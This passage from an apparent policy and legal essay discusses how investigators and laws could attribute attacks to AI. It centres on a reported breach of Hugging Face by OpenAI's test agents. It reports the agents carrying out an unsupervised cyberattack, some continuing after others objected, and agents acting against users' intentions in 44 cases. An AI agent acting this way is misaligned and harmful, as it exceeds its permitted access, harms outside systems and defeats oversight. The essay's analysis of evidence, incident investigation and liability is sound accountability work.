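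OpenAI asked the outsiders to examine only events from June 26 to July 13, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company's own report covers events before and after the attack. This limit especially affected the question of whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that people at OpenAI first noticed related behaviour in May, which is important evidence on that question.

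This investigation came closest to a counterfactual finding. METR concluded that the agents had together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so their cooperation was a but-for cause of those milestones. That does not show that any single agent was a but-for cause. Engadget reports that when some agents objected on ethical grounds, others continued in their place, so the breach looks like an overdetermined harm. One coordinating agent gave out about 10 percent of the assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had done work that originated with it. Even if that agent had been removed, another might have taken over.

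OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the breach depended partly on OpenAI's choice to run the test without those safeguards, which would be relevant to fault. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

### How far the findings go

The table uses the words of whoever made each finding where they are available. The deaths exclude the attackers.

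| Attack | Who judged AI's role | What they found | Kind of finding | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Sheriff | ChatGPT "utilized to help" build a device | Use | 0 |
| Palm Springs | FBI | Suspects used a chat program to help plan the attack | Use | 0 |
| Pirkkala | Finnish police | Hundreds of searches with AI | Amount of use | 0 |
| Florida State University | Attorney general | ChatGPT "may have likely been used to assist" | Possible assistance | 2 |
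| Tumbler Ridge | Mother Jones | Conversations with praise and practical advice | Encouragement and advice | 8 |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Share of labour | None reported |
| Hugging Face | METR | Agents achieved together what they could not have achieved alone | But-for finding about cooperation | None reported |

For the attacks that people directed, none of these findings shows whether the attack would have happened without AI. The police had other questions to answer, such as who was responsible and whether anyone else was in danger. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs the main suspect was dead, so there was little legal reason to measure how much each source of help contributed.

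No human attacker would have carried out the Hugging Face breach if the AI agents had not existed, so AI was clearly necessary for it. It is harder to tell which model was necessary, because OpenAI's test included both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. A regulator would need to know whether either model's agents would have succeeded without the other's.

None of these cases came close to SB 53's threshold. At Tumbler Ridge, eight people died and, Western Standard reports, two others were seriously injured. A shooting by a person would not involve any of the conduct on SB 53's list, even if it killed 60 people. The bombings would not either, because conventional explosives are not among the listed weapons. The Hugging Face breach did involve listed conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack, but it caused far too little harm.

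Prosecutors may soon need stronger findings about AI's role in attacks. Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). A bipartisan group of US senators wants to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Evidence that an attacker consulted a chatbot may be enough to open an investigation, but not to convict the chatbot's developer of aiding a crime.

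### Logs, models and outside access

An investigator who has only the chatbot's log can easily overestimate the chatbot's role, because the log includes every question the attacker asked it but not the books he read or the conversations he had elsewhere. In the hospital case, investigators would need several kinds of records to judge what chatbot A contributed.

| Record | What it could establish |
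|---|---|
| Complete conversations with times, including A's answers | Whether A gave the attacker the commands before he entered the network |
| The hospital's network records | Whether he used those commands and whether they worked |
| His browsing history and conversations with model B | Whether he already had the same help |
| The exact version and settings of A | Whether A would give the same answers again |
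| Safety alerts and staff messages at A's developer | What the developer knew before the attack |

The Las Vegas slides list questions, which make up only part of the first row. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reporters have described some of the answers, but the public does not know how complete the copies are.

Developers change their chatbots often, so an investigator needs the version that the attacker used. A developer that withdraws a model should keep its weights, the hidden instructions it ran with and the filters around it. Investigators could then send it the attacker's questions many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If the model gives the dangerous commands in 90 of 100 attempts, its safeguards hardly mattered, but if it gives them only once, the attacker was lucky or unusually persistent.

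Investigators could send the attacker's questions to other chatbots and to people with a search engine. This would show whether equivalent help was available, though not whether this attacker would have looked for it. The test would be slow, and a secure laboratory would have to run it because it would produce dangerous material. The results would still be better evidence about one attack than success rates for attackers in general.

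Requiring AI companies to keep every conversation would help investigators but harm other users' privacy. In May 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. A narrower rule could require a company to preserve a suspect's account as soon as it learns of an attack or bans the suspect for planning violence. That rule would have covered Van Rootselaar's first account eight months before the shootings, but it would not recover chats that an attacker had erased before anyone noticed them planning an attack.

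Outsiders also need access to more than logs. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, these researchers should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, much longer than SB 53's 15-day deadline.

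AI's role in attacks by people is hard to judge partly because police, prosecutors and companies each have reasons to keep records secret. A court could let an independent expert examine the records under a confidentiality order and publish only a finding about causation. For example, the expert could report that A's commands had worked after a week of failure without publishing the commands.

### SB 1047's duty to make harm attributable

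The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, before anything went wrong, to make a model's critical harms attributable to it. The duty covered the actions of the model and its derivatives and the resulting harms, but only "to the extent reasonably possible". AGORA's copy of the bill does not prescribe a method. A developer might have kept logs, given each agent an identifier or trained a fingerprint into the model so that investigators could recognise copies.

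The duty would have been most useful for models like C, whose developer released the weights and cannot see what people do with them. C's developer would have had to consider whether investigators could trace B back to C, but not guarantee that they could, since someone might remove the fingerprint.

The wording fits an agent that breaks into a network better than a chatbot that answers questions. A developer could argue that deaths caused by a user do not "result from" the model's actions. The state could reply that writing an answer is an action, and that the bill's definition of critical harm expressly included attacks carried out with a model's precise instructions. The state's reading seems better, because the duty would otherwise omit many of the harms the bill was meant to cover.

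In the Hugging Face breach, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. SB 1047's attribution duty may not have covered this failure, because it applied before a developer used a model for anything beyond training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance, or made it available to others, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. The state could have argued that an evaluation without adequate isolation was not reasonable or, if OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, that the duty already applied to that model.

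SB 53 has no equivalent duty. It requires a developer to give its reasons for treating an event as a reportable incident, but not to keep the conversations or model versions that would support those reasons.

EU law has partial substitutes. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but Chatbot A is not a high-risk system. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer, because a provider that has to analyse the inputs and outputs behind an incident has a reason to keep them. However, the provider only has to investigate with whatever evidence exists, and it might have little if it deleted the conversations under its normal policy.

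California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio with hidden data that identifies the system that made them. It does not apply to text, so the commands A wrote for the hospital's attacker would carry no such mark.
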